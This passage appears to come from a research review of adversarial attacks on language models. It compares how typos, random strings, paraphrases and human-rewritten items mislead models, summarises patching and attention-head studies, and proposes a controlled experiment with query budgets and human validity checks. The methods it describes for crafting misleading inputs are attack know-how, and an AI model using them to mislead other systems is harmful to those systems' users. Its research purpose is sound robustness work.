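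More divergence didn't mean more wrong answers. In a further test with three other kinds of typo, the divergence in Llama 3's final layer was about five times that in Phi-3.5's, yet Llama 3 kept 87% to 90% of its correct answers and Phi-3.5 only 60% to 72%. Ranking attacks by how much they disturb a model internally could therefore give a different order from ranking them by how often they mislead it.

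Labiosa and colleagues also restored the clean vectors one layer at a time and checked whether the right answer returned. This technique, activation patching, worked reliably on only two of the five models, Phi-3.5 and Llama 3. In both, patching helped most in roughly the first eight layers and generally did not help in the layers that diverged most. The correlations between divergence and recovery were between −0.72 and −0.88. However, neighbouring layers behave so similarly that each correlation is based on the equivalent of only three to five independent observations.

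### Attention heads

Chan and colleagues used the same technique on smaller parts of a model, the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2. A head lets the model draw on information from earlier tokens. Some heads tend to copy, making the tokens they attend to more likely to appear in the output. The more a head copied, the more of the damage restoring its clean output tended to repair, with a correlation of 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffled ones. The association remained after they controlled for each head's layer and the size of its weights, but they caution that it doesn't show that copying is the cause.

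They also compared the internal vectors of the clean and changed texts directly, and found that random character changes and typos produced the vectors least like the originals. They acknowledge that this comparison is flawed, because a typo usually changes the number of tokens, so the tenth token of the changed text may belong to a different word from the tenth token of the clean one. This misalignment accounts for some of the measured difference.

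Zhu and colleagues estimated which words most influenced a model's answer. In one example, a distracting random string at the end of the instruction drew influence away from "good", the word that determined the review's sentiment. In another, which contained typos, influence moved from "awful" in the review to the misspelt "Qetermine" in the instruction. These two examples show that such shifts can happen, but not how often.

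Neither of the two 2026 studies tested paraphrases or human-written items. They help explain how damaged words cause errors, but using layers or heads to explain why the families rank as they do would be pure conjecture.

### Why did the paraphrases do so little harm?

In *Brittlebench*, paraphrases hardly affected most models. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to rewording, or that the paraphrases may be easier than the originals because GPT-4o wrote them and language models tend to produce standard, uniform wording. They add that models may do better on text written by other models.

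The second reading would explain why both Llama 3.1 models scored higher on the paraphrased questions. It also fits earlier research that Romanou and colleagues cite, in which models consistently scored lower when people had paraphrased the instructions. The comparison is loose because that research changed the instructions instead of the questions and used older models.

Other results in *Brittlebench* are harder to reconcile with the idea that GPT-4o's paraphrases only made the questions easier. When the prompt included worked examples, the larger Llama 3.1 model lost 3 to 4 points on the paraphrases instead of gaining 2, and Qwen 3 8B's loss grew from less than 1 point to about 3. Easier questions should have raised scores, or at least not lowered them, both with and without worked examples.

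The results don't settle which reading is right.

### A fair comparison

To separate these causes, researchers would have to test every family on the same items and target model, with the same query budget and human validity check. None of the five tests does this. PromptAttack comes closest, but its size limits differed between levels, a program rather than people checked the meaning, and it included no human-crafted examples.

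A better experiment could start with 1,000 clean items that the target model answers correctly in every one of several runs. It would test word changes, rewrites, distractions and human-crafted text as four separate groups, each with 50 queries per item. In the human-crafted group, people could rewrite each item however they liked, as long as the right answer stayed the same. Every human-crafted item would then have a clean original, which most existing ones lack.

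Five readers would label each text that misled the target, without knowing which group it came from. They would also label some clean texts, to show how often people disagree about ordinary items. A text would count as valid if at least four readers gave it the original label, including texts with distractions. For group $g$ and a budget of $B$ queries, the score would be

$$S_g(B) = \frac{\text{items with a valid text that misled the target within } B \text{ queries}}{\text{all items}}$$

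With 1,000 items and scores near 30%, a gap of more than about 4 points between two groups would be unlikely to arise by chance. A few additions would test the separate explanations:

| Explanation | Additional comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | scores after 1, 10 and 50 queries | near-synonyms overtake typos as the budget grows |
| Transfer | the finished texts on a second model | searched text loses more force than fixed phrases |
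| Harder questions | plainly worded items that need the same reasoning | the model fails the plain items about as often |
| Unfamiliar tokens | typos and split words at equal rates | both do similar damage |
| Easier paraphrases | paraphrases by people and by a language model, without feedback | only the human ones lower the score |

The human-written group would be the slowest to produce. At the pace of the crowdworkers who replaced words in film reviews, writing 1,000 items would take about 460 hours, not counting the time to check labels. Shorter texts or a smaller sample would reduce the time, but with 250 items, two groups would have to differ by about 8 points to be told apart, twice the gap needed with 1,000.
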